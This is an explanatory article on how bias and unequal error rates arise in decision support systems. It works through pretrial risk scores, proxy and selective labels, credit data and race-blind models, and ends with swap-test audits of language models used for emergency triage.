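# Bias and Unequal Errors in AI Decision Support for High-Stakes Decisions

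## What a decision support system does and what counts as an error

A decision support system is software that gives a score, a ranking or a recommendation to a person who makes the final decision. Judges use such systems to help decide whether someone under arrest should await trial at home or in jail. Bank staff use them for loans, recruiters for job applications, doctors for diagnoses and child protection agencies for reports of abuse. Both the software and the people who use it make mistakes, and their mistakes can harm one group more than another. These unequal errors may come from the records, the formula, the cutoff between high and low risk, the person's response to the advice, or what happens afterwards.

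Concern about bias in decision systems goes back to early business computing. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built an early computer system for the Bank of America in the 1950s, argued that computerized banking helped large institutions cement existing hierarchies (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). In the 1980s, a British medical school built a program to sort applications and modeled it on its own past admissions. The program disadvantaged women and people with an immigrant background, much as the school's staff had (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018, *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*). Research grew quickly after 2016, when the news site ProPublica alleged that COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts, was unfair to Black defendants.

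### One case, from records to consequence

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a risk score that courts in New Jersey, Arizona and elsewhere in the United States use before trial. It combines nine factors to predict three outcomes: a missed court date, a new arrest and a new arrest for a violent offense (Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, *How the PSA Works*). The PSA is a points table, so a reader can work through a case by hand, although Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) does not allow court staff to do so, because they might make mistakes. Like the PSA, most risk instruments now in use rest on older statistical methods rather than machine learning, according to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in judging.

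Suppose police in New Jersey arrest a 22-year-old man for a nonviolent offense serious enough to make him legally eligible for detention. He is already awaiting trial on another charge, has one misdemeanor conviction, and missed one court date last year.

Staff first code each factor from the man's record. Arizona Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) limits them to adult criminal and court-appearance records, so they may not use his juvenile history or anything he says in an interview. A missed court date counts even if the court later dismissed the case, but not if he missed it because he was in jail.

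Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists the points used to calculate his scores. For the risk of a new arrest, he gets 2 points for being under 23, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the misdemeanor and 1 for the missed date. The total of 7 converts to a score of 5 on a scale from 1 to 6. He scores 4 on the separate scale for missing court and has too few points for a violence flag. One different fact would change his arrest score, to 4 if the police had arrested him after his 23rd birthday or to 6 if he had ever served a jail sentence.

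To turn a score into a recommendation, somebody has to set a threshold, the value above which the system flags a case. New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework* (2024) sets it between 5 and 6, and a 6 on either scale leads to "No Release Recommended" for anyone eligible for detention. The man in our example scored a 4 and a 5, just below the threshold, so the recommendation is release with a phone call and a face-to-face meeting every other week.

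Other places set the threshold differently. In Superior Court of Calaveras County's *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, from California, a 4 for appearance and a 6 for arrest still lead to release, at level 3. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Promoting Success* holds that a matrix of this kind should never include detention. So the same score can count against release in one state and set the terms of release in another. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold normative, which seems right, since no amount of data can settle how much risk justifies jailing someone.

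The recommendation can also depend on factors other than the score. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* notes that someone with a clean record gets a very low score even when the current charge is a first-degree violent offense. New Jersey deals with this by listing serious charges, including murder, that lead to "No Release Recommended" regardless of the score.

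The judge then makes the decision. In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's notation, the tool computes a prediction *f*(*X*) from recorded facts *X*, while the judge forms a prediction *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*). Here *U* is information that no database holds, such as signs of remorse, and *ε* is noise, such as fatigue or a defendant's demeanor. The judge may also consider matters other than prediction, for example deterrence. A final decision that departs from the recommendation is an override. The tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking is called automation bias.

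Even the judge's decision does not determine whether a person stays in jail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges choose between cash bail and release on a signature. Some people pay the bail and go home, while others are granted release on a signature but stay in jail because immigration or other authorities have placed a hold on them. Records later show whether police rearrested the people who went home, but nobody finds out what those who stayed in jail would have done if released.

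The sequence is similar in other fields, with one important difference in each:

- **Hiring:** an employer must first decide what a good employee is, and high sales and punctuality will favor different applicants.
- **Lending:** a bank employee weighs a credit score, and repayment becomes visible only for people who got a loan.
- **Diagnosis:** the system estimates a present fact, whether the patient has the disease, so there is a truth to check at the time.
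- **Child protection:** the score helps staff decide whether to send a social worker, so a flag opens an inquiry and does not settle the case.

### Four outcomes and the rates they yield

Once a threshold turns scores into a yes or a no, every case falls into one of four cells. The invented numbers here describe 1,000 people under arrest, sorted by what each would do if released.

| | System flags | System does not flag | Total |
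|---|---|---|---|
| Would be arrested again | 150 (true positives) | 50 (false negatives) | 200 |
| Would not be arrested again | 100 (false positives) | 700 (true negatives) | 800 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

"Positive" means only that the system flagged the person. Four quantities follow from the table:

- The **base rate** is the share of the whole group that truly has the outcome: 200 / 1,000 = 20%.
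- The **false positive rate** is the share wrongly flagged among people without the outcome: 100 / 800 = 12.5%.
- The **false negative rate** is the share wrongly not flagged among people with the outcome: 50 / 200 = 25%.
- The **positive predictive value** is the share of flagged people who truly have the outcome: 150 / 250 = 60%.

Of the 250 people flagged, 100 would not have been arrested again, which is 40%. That figure is easy to mistake for the false positive rate, which divides the same 100 people by everyone who would not have been arrested again and is less than a third as large. Accuracy, the share of all cases that the system gets right, is 85% here, but it is a poor guide because a system that never flagged anyone would reach 80% and miss every person who was arrested again.

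These are errors in the yes-or-no flag, not in the score behind it. In the Calaveras matrix, an arrest score of 6 corresponds to a 47% chance of staying free of arrest. If that estimate is right and a court detained everyone with a 6, nearly half of them would be false positives, even though the score was correct about the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* notes more generally that a prediction that seven in ten people will reoffend can be accurate even if a particular person among them does not.

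Moving the threshold reduces one type of error and increases the other. Suppose the court lowers the threshold so that the system flags 400 people, 180 of them correctly. False negatives drop from 50 to 20, while false positives rise from 100 to 220. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each error is. Ben-Michael and colleagues give a false negative a weight of 1 and a false positive some other weight, here *w*. The weighted total of errors is then 50 + 100*w* with the higher threshold and 20 + 220*w* with the lower one. The two are equal when *w* is 0.25, so the lower threshold is better only for someone who thinks a false positive is less than a quarter as bad as a false negative.

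That weight depends on the field. In a bail court that detains everyone who is flagged, the lower threshold prevents 30 new arrests and jails 120 more people who would not have been arrested. In a clinic, the same change gets 30 more sick patients treated and sends 120 more healthy ones for a second test. Most people would accept that trade-off far more readily in the clinic than in the court. In child protection, both errors are serious because a false positive puts an innocent family under investigation and a false negative leaves a child in danger.

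Hiring tends to reverse which kind of error harms the person being assessed. A flag there usually marks a promising applicant, so the person harmed is the good candidate whom the system fails to flag (a false negative) and nobody calls. Comparing error rates across fields means little without knowing whether a flag brings a benefit or a burden.

### Three senses of bias

People who argue about bias in these systems often mean different things by the word. Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, sorted 6,520 articles by topic and found usages ranging from a tunable statistical parameter to a social and ethical problem. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, had already complained that the word is sometimes a neutral description and sometimes an accusation. For decisions about people,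 it is useful to distinguish three senses.

Bias can mean **statistical error**, where estimates are consistently too high or too low. If a tool puts the risk of a new arrest at 20% on average and the true figure is 30%, it is biased in this sense, even if it underestimates everyone's risk by the same amount.

It can also mean **unequal error between groups**. The 1,000 people in the table could consist of two groups of 500, each with 400 people who would not be arrested again. If 20 of the 100 false positives were in one group and 80 in the other, the false positive rates would be 5% and 20%. This difference of 15 percentage points is a gap, and the combined table would not show it.

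The last sense is **unjust treatment**, which Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum called "bias of moral import" in 1996. It does not require a prediction. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, gives the example of Toronto-area school boards that assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order. The boards were late in hiring teachers, and the classes at the end of the alphabet had none at first. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for school to start. Stinson also supervised a university exam in a hall where alphabetical order had placed almost only Asian students. That hall was as good as the others, so the sorting harmed no one.

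None of the three guarantees another. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, imagine a university where racism holds some students back. A model that learns from its records will correctly predict lower grades for those students. The prediction has no statistical error, but a university that used it for admissions would be penalizing students for its own conduct. Conversely, some differences between groups are harmless. *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (2022) reserves the word "bias" for an unjustified direct causal effect, and "disparity" for a causal path that includes at least one such effect. A model that flags older patients more often for a disease that age causes would show a difference, but neither bias nor disparity. These definitions help locate where something went wrong, but they don't determine which effects are justified, which is usually what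 the parties disagree about.

### Amplification, and compared with what

Amplification means that a gap in final decisions is larger than in a stated comparison case, such as people deciding alone, the system deciding alone, or an earlier period. Machine learning researchers often compare a model's output with its training data instead. In the usage that *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) describes, a model amplifies bias if its output is more skewed than that data, so a model that exactly reproduces very unequal data does not amplify bias.

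The choice of comparison can reverse the verdict. Take these invented false positive rates for a bail court and two groups of defendants:

| Who decides | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges alone | 10% | 14% | 4 points |
| System alone | 10% | 22% | 12 points |
| Judges with the system | 10% | 18% | 8 points |
| Judges in the year before the system arrived | 11% | 21% | 10 points |

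The judges follow the system about halfway. With their oversight, the gap is a third smaller than the system alone would produce, but still twice as large as it would be if the judges decided without the system. The court's annual figures, taken alone, show that the gap has fallen by a fifth since the system came in. All of these statements are true, so someone who wants to praise or condemn the system can choose whichever supports their view.

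The row for the judges alone is the relevant one when a court is deciding whether to give its judges the score. The earlier year is a weak substitute because the judges, the police and the mix of cases may all have changed since. The better method is to show judges the score in a random half of cases, as in the design Ben-Michael and colleagues set out. This also gets around part of the problem that nobody knows what detained people would have done, because random assignment gives both halves about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. If 720 such people go free in the half without the score and only 700 in the half with it, the score has added about 20 false positives, even though no one can tell which detainees they are. It is harder to establish what the system would do alone because no court lets it decide, and the same method gives only a range.

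Joint decisions can also be less equal across kinds of case than those of the person or the system alone. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) constructs an example with three kinds of case. The gap in average error between the best-served and worst-served kinds is 0.80 for the person, 0.83 for the system and 0.84 for the two together, although the joint decision has the lowest error overall. The joint gap is larger because the person relies almost entirely on the system where it is nearly perfect, but only about half the time where both do badly. The paper also proves that the joint gap cannot exceed the larger of the two separate gaps if the person is at least as accurate as the system on the kind of case the joint decision serves best, and the system is at least as accurate as the person on the kind it serves worst, or the reverse. The proof assumes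 that the joint error on each kind of case lies between the person's and the system's. A judge who overrode the system mainly when it was right could break that assumption.

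## How bias enters through data and the choice of what to predict

Developers build a score by fitting a formula to past cases, linking recorded facts about each person (the inputs) to a recorded outcome (the label). The label may measure the wrong thing, or it may exist only for some people. The inputs may be less reliable for one group, or may reveal who belongs to it. The people scored later may also differ from the people in the records. Each of these faults can make errors fall more heavily on one group, and collecting more of the same data fixes few of them.

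### Predicting a substitute for the outcome that matters

Records often lack the outcome that a decision is about, so developers choose a proxy label, a recorded outcome that stands in for it. The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that US hospitals used to select patients with complex illnesses for a program of extra nursing and appointments. The algorithm was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but its proxy label was each patient's total medical cost in the following year.

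*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The researchers had the algorithm's scores, the insurance claims used to calculate them, and each patient's later costs and health, including laboratory results. The algorithm did not use race as an input. The hospital automatically put forward patients at or above the 97th percentile of scores, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

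At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The researchers then simulated a fairer list by replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients put forward automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. Sick Black patients bore the error because the system failed to flag them.

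The score predicted cost well. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, including transport, competing demands from work and child care, distrust of the health system, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. Whatever the causes, an accurate forecast of cost was bound to understate how ill Black patients were.

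The researchers next trained three models in the same way on different labels and looked at the patients whom each one ranked in the top 3%:

| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
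| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label affected who got help far more than it affected how well the models performed. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Switching to a label that combined health with cost, while keeping the same inputs and training method, cut that excess by 84%, to 7,758. Doctors had corrected much less of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores.

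More cost data would not have helped, since the bias was just as visible in 3.7 million records as in one hospital's. A small amount of better data can reveal the problem. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) compared the same three kinds of label on only 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, and identified the label that produced the least bias.

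Arrest is a proxy for crime, much as cost is a proxy for illness, but there is no equivalent of laboratory results to check it against, because offenses that police never hear about leave no record. The direction of the bias also appears to vary by offense. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) reports ample evidence that minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offenses, but its own data on violent offenses known to police in 16 states point the other way. Police made an arrest in 56% of cases with a White offender and 42% of cases with a Black offender. The difference was large for robbery (36% against 19%) and small for murder (73% against 67%).

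Much of that difference comes from where people live, because police agencies make fewer arrests per offense in areas where a larger share of offenders are Black. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes against Black victims, and that communities that distrust the police may cooperate less. A model trained on arrests could therefore overstate Black defendants' risk of drug crime and understate their risk of assault.

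*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) states more confidently that arrest data are biased against Black people. In the COMPAS data, it finds a gap of 12% to 19% in recorded reoffending between otherwise similar Black and White people, and attributes it largely to biased arrests. Biased arrests could explain the gap, but so could a difference between the two groups that the data don't record.

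When a model is trained on a proxy, such as arrests in place of crime, adding an input can make its predictions of the true outcome worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, give the example of two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed area. If the area itself has little effect on crime, that person has probably committed fewer offenses, because each offense there is more likely to lead to an arrest. For the same reason, that person is more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighborhood as an input therefore improves the model's predictions of arrests but makes it less accurate about crime. In general, an input has this effect if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, it is correlated with the proxy and the true outcome in opposite directions.

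The crime example relies on simulated offenses, so it shows only what would follow under certain assumptions. The evidence from health care is stronger because the data include a measure of need. Using a synthetic version of the hospital data, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 inputs and one with 128 that excluded past costs and demographics. The model with fewer inputs selected more high-need patients, and more Black patients, at every program size.

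Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that a hiring system trained to predict punctuality can penalize poorer workers with longer journeys. Other labels are earlier decisions by people, such as an emergency triage nurse's judgment of how urgently a patient needs care. *Demographic Factors Associated with Triage Acuity, Admission and Length of Stay* (Coggan, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 389,835 visits to a Boston hospital from 2011 to 2019, matching patients on complaint, pain, vital signs and other facts known at triage. The odds that a nurse rated a patient as urgent were 24% lower for Black patients than for White patients, 21% lower for Hispanic patients and 11% lower for Asian patients. They were 16% higher for men than for women. If nurses rated 40% of White patients as urgent, they would rate about 34% of Black patients as urgent.

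Researchers build prediction tools from public records like these. A model trained to reproduce the nurses' ratings would learn to rate Black patients as less urgent, and training it on more visits to the same hospital would only make it reproduce that pattern more precisely. The study can't establish how much of the difference in ratings is a mistake, because the matched patients may still have differed in how ill they were. A label based on what later happened to each patient would be a better test of how urgent the case was.

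### Outcomes known only for some people

Even a good label may be missing for many people, such as defendants who stay in jail and applicants who get no loan. Such labels are called selective labels. The missing cases are not a random sample, because a judge or loan officer chose them.

Suppose two groups each contain 100 defendants with identical records, and 30 in each group would be arrested again if released. Judges detain 40 from each group. In group A they are good at spotting who is dangerous, perhaps because they know the neighborhood or read people's manner better. In group B they do no better than chance. The numbers are invented:

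| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would be arrested again if all were released | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Detained | 40 | 40 |
| Detained who would have been arrested again | 24 | 12 |
| Released | 60 | 60 |
| Released and arrested again | 6 | 18 |
| Rate that appears in the data | 10% | 30% |

A model that can tell the groups apart will learn that group B is three times as risky, although the true risk is the same. With a threshold of 20%, it would flag everyone in group B with this record and no one in group A. Testing the model on released defendants would not reveal the mistake, because its predictions of 10% for group A and 30% for group B exactly match the observed rates. Ten times as many released defendants would give the same two rates. If judges had been better at judging risk in group B, group A would have looked riskier instead, so the records alone don't show which group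 the model favors.

The same difficulty affects any audit that requires outcomes. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) warns against computing gaps only among accepted people, and considers filling in the missing outcomes with a second model's predictions. The filled-in outcomes are only as accurate as that model. Comparing selection rates avoids the problem because it doesn't require outcomes, but it can't detect errors.

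Selective labels can even reverse a model's ranking. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models to read electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, from patients who had undergone an invasive heart test. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The models scored 0.74 to 0.77 at predicting which tested patients would receive a procedure to restore blood flow, but 0.38 to 0.48 at predicting death and other serious heart events within 30 days among untested patients.

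Some dangerous heart conditions don't show on an ECG. Doctors usually order the invasive test for a patient with a normal-looking ECG only if something else, such as symptoms or a blood result, worries them. Among tested patients, a normal ECG therefore often goes with disease, and a model trained on these patients learns to treat it as a warning, even though it is a good sign in untested patients.

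The outcomes differed between the two groups of patients, which could account for some of the drop. But Schubert and colleagues reproduced the reversal in a simulation with a single outcome. The score there was exactly right for tested patients, so a larger sample of them could not have improved the score. This mechanism can occur without race or sex playing a part, but it causes unequal errors when doctors test one group less often or for different reasons.

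It helps to have some information about the people with missing outcomes. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, use the fact that New York City assigns bail judges to cases almost at random, and that some judges release more people than others. Suppose that judges release 70%, 80% and 90% of defendants, and that the misconduct rates among the people they release are 20%, 22% and 24%. Extending this trend to a judge who releases everyone gives an estimated misconduct rate of 26% for all defendants, including those whom real judges detain. The estimate depends on the trend continuing beyond the most lenient judges.

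In lending, researchers can sometimes see how rejected applicants handle other debts. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) checked whether people turned down for a mortgage later defaulted on other loans, such as a car loan. Among approved applicants, default on other loans was highly correlated with default on the mortgage, so it is a reasonable substitute for the missing mortgage outcome.

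### Noisier and thinner records

A score can also be less informative for one group without being too high or too low on average. Blattner and Nelson examined a widely used US credit score in a panel of 50 million people. Its AUC for predicting default was 7% to 9% lower for minority and low-income mortgage applicants than for others. One reason is that many minority and low-income applicants have "thin files", with few past loans or a short credit history.

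Noise in credit scores harms reliable borrowers who can't show that they are reliable. If true risk and noise both follow a bell curve, a sensible lender gives a score a weight of *s*²/(*s*² + *n*²), where *s* is the spread of true risk and *n* is the spread of the noise. The weight is one half when the two spreads are equal and one fifth when the spread of the noise is twice as large. An applicant who scores 10 points better than average then counts as 5 points better with the first weight and 2 points better with the second. Noise also helps risky borrowers, because the lender treats them as closer to average than they are. Blattner and Nelson estimate that the spread of the noise is more than twice as large for minority applicants as for other applicants.

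Better modeling left most of this gap in place, whether it used separate models for each group, extra weight on minority borrowers or machine learning on hundreds of credit-file details. Differences in the content of the files, such as their length and variety, explained about half of the gap. In a simulated mortgage market, giving every group equally precise scores reduced the gap in approval rates by up to half.

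Whether more data helps depends on what is missing. If a group has too few people in the data, adding more of them will help. For example, an estimated default rate of 20% has a standard error of 8 percentage points with 25 borrowers, but only 0.8 with 2,500. If borrowers' credit files are thin, meaning they contain little information, adding more thin files will not fill in the missing details. Lenders would need more information about each borrower, such as a longer payment history.

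Collecting more data also doesn't fix information that staff or patients report less reliably for some groups. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black. Only 5.9% of Black participants reported a family history of colorectal cancer, compared with 8.4% of White participants, although Black participants developed the disease more often. A reported family history was associated with 74% higher odds of cancer among White participants, but with no detectable difference among Black participants. Because most participants were Black, having too few Black people in the data can't explain the problem.

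### Deleting race or sex from the inputs

Removing race or sex from the data does not necessarily remove bias. The health algorithm had no access to race, and neither did the bail models in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021). Both bail models, a simple regression and a more sophisticated machine learning model, gave worse scores to Black defendants than to White defendants with the same true risk. A swap test that changed only the race on file would not have detected the bias in any of these systems, because none of them used race as an input.

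Race still had an influence because other inputs stood in for it. For a score that adds up weighted inputs, Arnold and colleagues write the resulting gap as

Δ = Γ₁β₁ + Γ₂β₂ + … + Γ*ₖ*β*ₖ*

Here β is the weight that the model gives an input, and Γ is the difference in that input between Black and White defendants *who have the same true risk of misconduct*. Suppose biased policing has left Black defendants with half a conviction more, on average, than equally risky White defendants. If each conviction adds 4 percentage points to the score, this input alone raises their scores by an average of 2 points, even though the calculation doesn't use race.

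In the New York data, every input Arnold and colleagues examined differed between equally risky Black and White defendants, and nearly all the differences raised Black defendants' scores. A conventional model scored Black defendants 2.5 percentage points, or about 8%, higher than equally risky White defendants. To remove the gap, Arnold and colleagues subtract from each input the part that race accounts for among people with equal risk. This requires the developer to use race, which may be illegal under US anti-discrimination law.

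Leaving group membership out of a model's inputs sometimes equalizes acceptance rates between groups. In simulations in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), it did so when past discrimination had distorted only the label, but not when discrimination had also distorted the other inputs. The New York data seem closer to the second case.

In the cancer study, leaving out race made predictions worse for Black participants. A model without race as an input has to weight family history the same way for everyone. This model lowered predicted risk too much when Black participants reported no family history, and it underestimated risk for Black participants as a whole. Zink and colleagues added race and let the weight on family history vary with it. Black participants then made up 74.4% of the half with the highest predicted risk, up from 66.1%, so more Black people would get priority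 for screening. Overall accuracy barely changed, with an AUC of 0.613 instead of 0.606.

The cancer model did better with race, and the health model did better without demographics, because the two had different faults. The cancer data had an unreliable *input*, which race helped the model discount. In the health program the *label* was biased, and information about race helped the model reproduce that bias. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) argues that letting an algorithm see race is sometimes the best way to reduce the harm from biased data. That advice is sound only for someone who has first checked the label. If the person who reads the score is biased, hiding race from the model has further effects.

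Adding more data of the same kind does not fix the problem of inputs that stand in for a person's group. With more cases, the model estimates the same weights more precisely, and more inputs make it easier to infer the person's group from the rest of the file.

### A different place or time

A model may be accurate where its developers built it and wrong elsewhere. Sometimes only the mix of people differs, and people with the same inputs still face the same risk. If the new place has many more young defendants, the model may have been trained on too few of them, and more records of young people from the original place would help. In other cases, people with the same inputs face a different risk in the new place, so more records from the original place would help little.

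The chance that an offense leads to an arrest can differ greatly between places. In Fogliato and colleagues' data, police in Nashville made an arrest in 54% of simple assaults, compared with 26% in Memphis, in the same state. If people in both cities committed such assaults at the same rate, a tool built in Nashville would predict roughly twice as many arrests for them in Memphis as actually occur. Since police recorded 89% of the offenders in Memphis as Black, the inflated scores would fall mostly on Black defendants. This is an inference from the arrest rates, not a test of a real tool, but it is a reason for caution about instruments like the Public Safety Assessment, which applies one table of points in many states.

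A model trained in another country can outperform one trained locally. Schubert and colleagues also trained models on patients in Chongqing, China, to recognize kinds of heart attack that tend to show on an ECG. On untested patients at a US hospital, these models reached an AUC of 0.68 to 0.71, while the three models trained on that hospital's own records did worse than chance. Another Chongqing model, trained to predict unstable angina, a heart condition that can occur without any change on an ECG, also did worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.31. In this case, how doctors had selected the patients and what the model predicted mattered more than the country the data came from.

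Using old records can have the same effect as using records from a distant place. The Boston triage records end in 2019, so a model built on them now would apply that decade's triage habits to today's patients.

The best safeguard is to check the model against outcomes from the place where it will be used. This is hard because a court or bank adopting the model also sees outcomes only for the people it releases or lends to. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) points out that these missing outcomes can make the relationship between inputs and risk appear to have changed when it hasn't. A court that compares the model's predictions with outcomes for its own released defendants could therefore reject a model that works or keep one that doesn't.

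## How language models treat otherwise identical cases differently

The models discussed so far learned from records of past cases, such as medical costs or arrests. A large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, learns mainly by predicting the next word in a large amount of text, and its developers then train it further to give helpful and safe answers. Hospitals have begun to pilot these models for emergency triage. Even without training on triage decisions, a model may treat two patients with the same symptoms differently because of associations it learned from its training text or differences in how the patients' notes are worded.

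### Associations and wording

*From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe a case of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. The model made the patient Black 97% of the time. Sarcoidosis is more common among Black Americans, but they make up far less than 97% of cases. A model with such a strong association might suspect the disease too readily in Black patients and miss it in White patients.

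Later training may add further biases. In Lee and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o mini rated Native Hawaiian women as more urgent than White men with the same symptoms, with average scores of 2.38 and 3.05 on a scale where 1 is the most urgent. This runs against the usual disparities in US health care. Lee and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected, but they could not check this inside a commercial model.

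Medical notes can carry bias too. Stigmatizing language is wording that casts doubt on, blames or disparages a patient, such as writing that a man "insists" he is in pain when "reports" would do. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* points out that staff often copy such terms from one record to the next, so words one nurse chose in irritation can reach every later reader, including a language model that works from the record.

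### The swap test

A swap test shows whether a signal of this kind changes the output. Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, applied one to triage with records from a Boston hospital:

1. **Build a case.** One describes "Keisha, 59-year-old female", with abdominal pain that she rates 8 out of 10 and a breathing rate of 46 a minute.
2. **Get the model's answer.** The model assigns a level on the Emergency Severity Index, the usual US triage scale, from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent).
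3. **Change one signal and ask again.** Keisha becomes "DeShawn, 59-year-old male", and every medical detail stays the same.
4. **Repeat.** The audit used 9,346 such pairs with each of five models.
5. **Count the changes.** The count covers how many pairs received two different levels, and which version came out as less urgent.

The replacement name has to suggest the same race as the original, or the test would change race along with sex. Other researchers swap race, income, housing or a label in the record.

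### Separating an effect from random variation

A language model can answer the same question differently when asked again, even at settings meant to remove randomness. If its answer changes when a demographic detail in a case is swapped, that is therefore evidence of bias only if answers change more often, or more consistently in one direction, than they do when the identical case is repeated.

The simplest check for random variation is to submit identical text twice. Young and Matthews did this for 499 cases with Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and the level changed in only 2 (0.4%). They did not repeat the check for the other four models, but their "blind" condition can substitute for it. In that condition, they deleted the name, sex and age from both versions of each case. The two texts should then be identical, so any difference in the level would be random variation.

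| Model | Level changed after swapping name and sex | Level changed with name, sex and age deleted | Woman rated less urgent | Man rated less urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 11.7% | 0.5% | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano (OpenAI) | 9.9% | 4.8% | 5.2% | 4.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (DeepSeek) | 12.0% | 11.9% | 8.2% | 3.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (Mistral AI) | 12.7% | 13.5% | 6.1% | 6.6% |
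| Nemotron 3 Super (NVIDIA) | 43.8% | 63.5% | 21.0% | 22.8% |

The last two columns split the first column of percentages by direction, using the ratios Young and Matthews report. They conclude that all five models are sensitive to gender, because each exceeded the 5% they had allowed in advance for random variation. The blind condition suggests that 5% was far too low for three models. Nemotron changed its answer more often when the text should have been identical than after a swap, so its 43.8% is poor evidence of gender bias.

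The direction of the changes is more informative, because random variation should lead a model to rate women and men as less urgent about equally often. DeepSeek's answers changed no more often after a swap than in the blind condition, but it rated the woman as less urgent in 8.2% of swapped pairs and the man in 3.8%, a difference of 44 pairs per 1,000. When name, sex and age were deleted, changes in the two directions were equally common. Gemini showed a smaller difference in the same direction, and Nemotron showed a slight one against men. The differences for GPT-4.1 Nano and Mistral were small enough that they could be due to chance.

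Another useful check is a placebo swap, which changes something that should not matter. When Young and Matthews replaced Keisha with Aaliyah, another name common among Black women, and made similar replacements in the other cases, DeepSeek's urgency rating changed in 9.9% of cases, about equally in both directions. When they kept the name and changed only the stated sex, DeepSeek rated women as less urgent 1.57 times as often as men. DeepSeek therefore seems to respond to sex, and not just to any edit.

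Researchers can also run every version many times and compare the averages. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a test of Chinese language models, used 19 cases with 32 patient profiles each and ran every prompt 25 times.

### When a different answer is medically justified

Sex, age and living conditions can affect what care a person needs, so a model is sometimes right to change its answer when these details change. Young and Matthews left 22 cases out of their comparison because the complaint was specific to one sex, such as those involving pregnancy or the prostate. They also kept age the same within each pair.

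The remaining cases are harder to judge. Lee and colleagues counted any change after a swap of sex or race as bias because the triage guidelines contain no explicit rules for demographic groups, although they accept that sex could sometimes justify a different decision. For chest pain, for example, DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent in 91 pairs and the man in 10, and for Gemini the ratio was almost 5 to 1. The higher rate of heart attacks in men might justify some of this gap, but the difference in heart attack rates narrows in old age, whereas Gemini's tendency to rate women as less urgent, measured across all complaints, grew with age. Gemini slightly favored women among patients aged 18 to 44, but among those over 65 it rated women as less urgent about twice as often as men.

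A language model can favor one group by drawing a reasonable-looking inference from a signal that is partly medical and partly social. Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, found that GPT-4o mini treated arrival by ambulance as a sign of greater urgency. In the study's Boston records, White patients were more likely than equally urgent Black patients to arrive by ambulance. Arrival by ambulance may well indicate a sicker patient, however, and the study was small and tested one older model.

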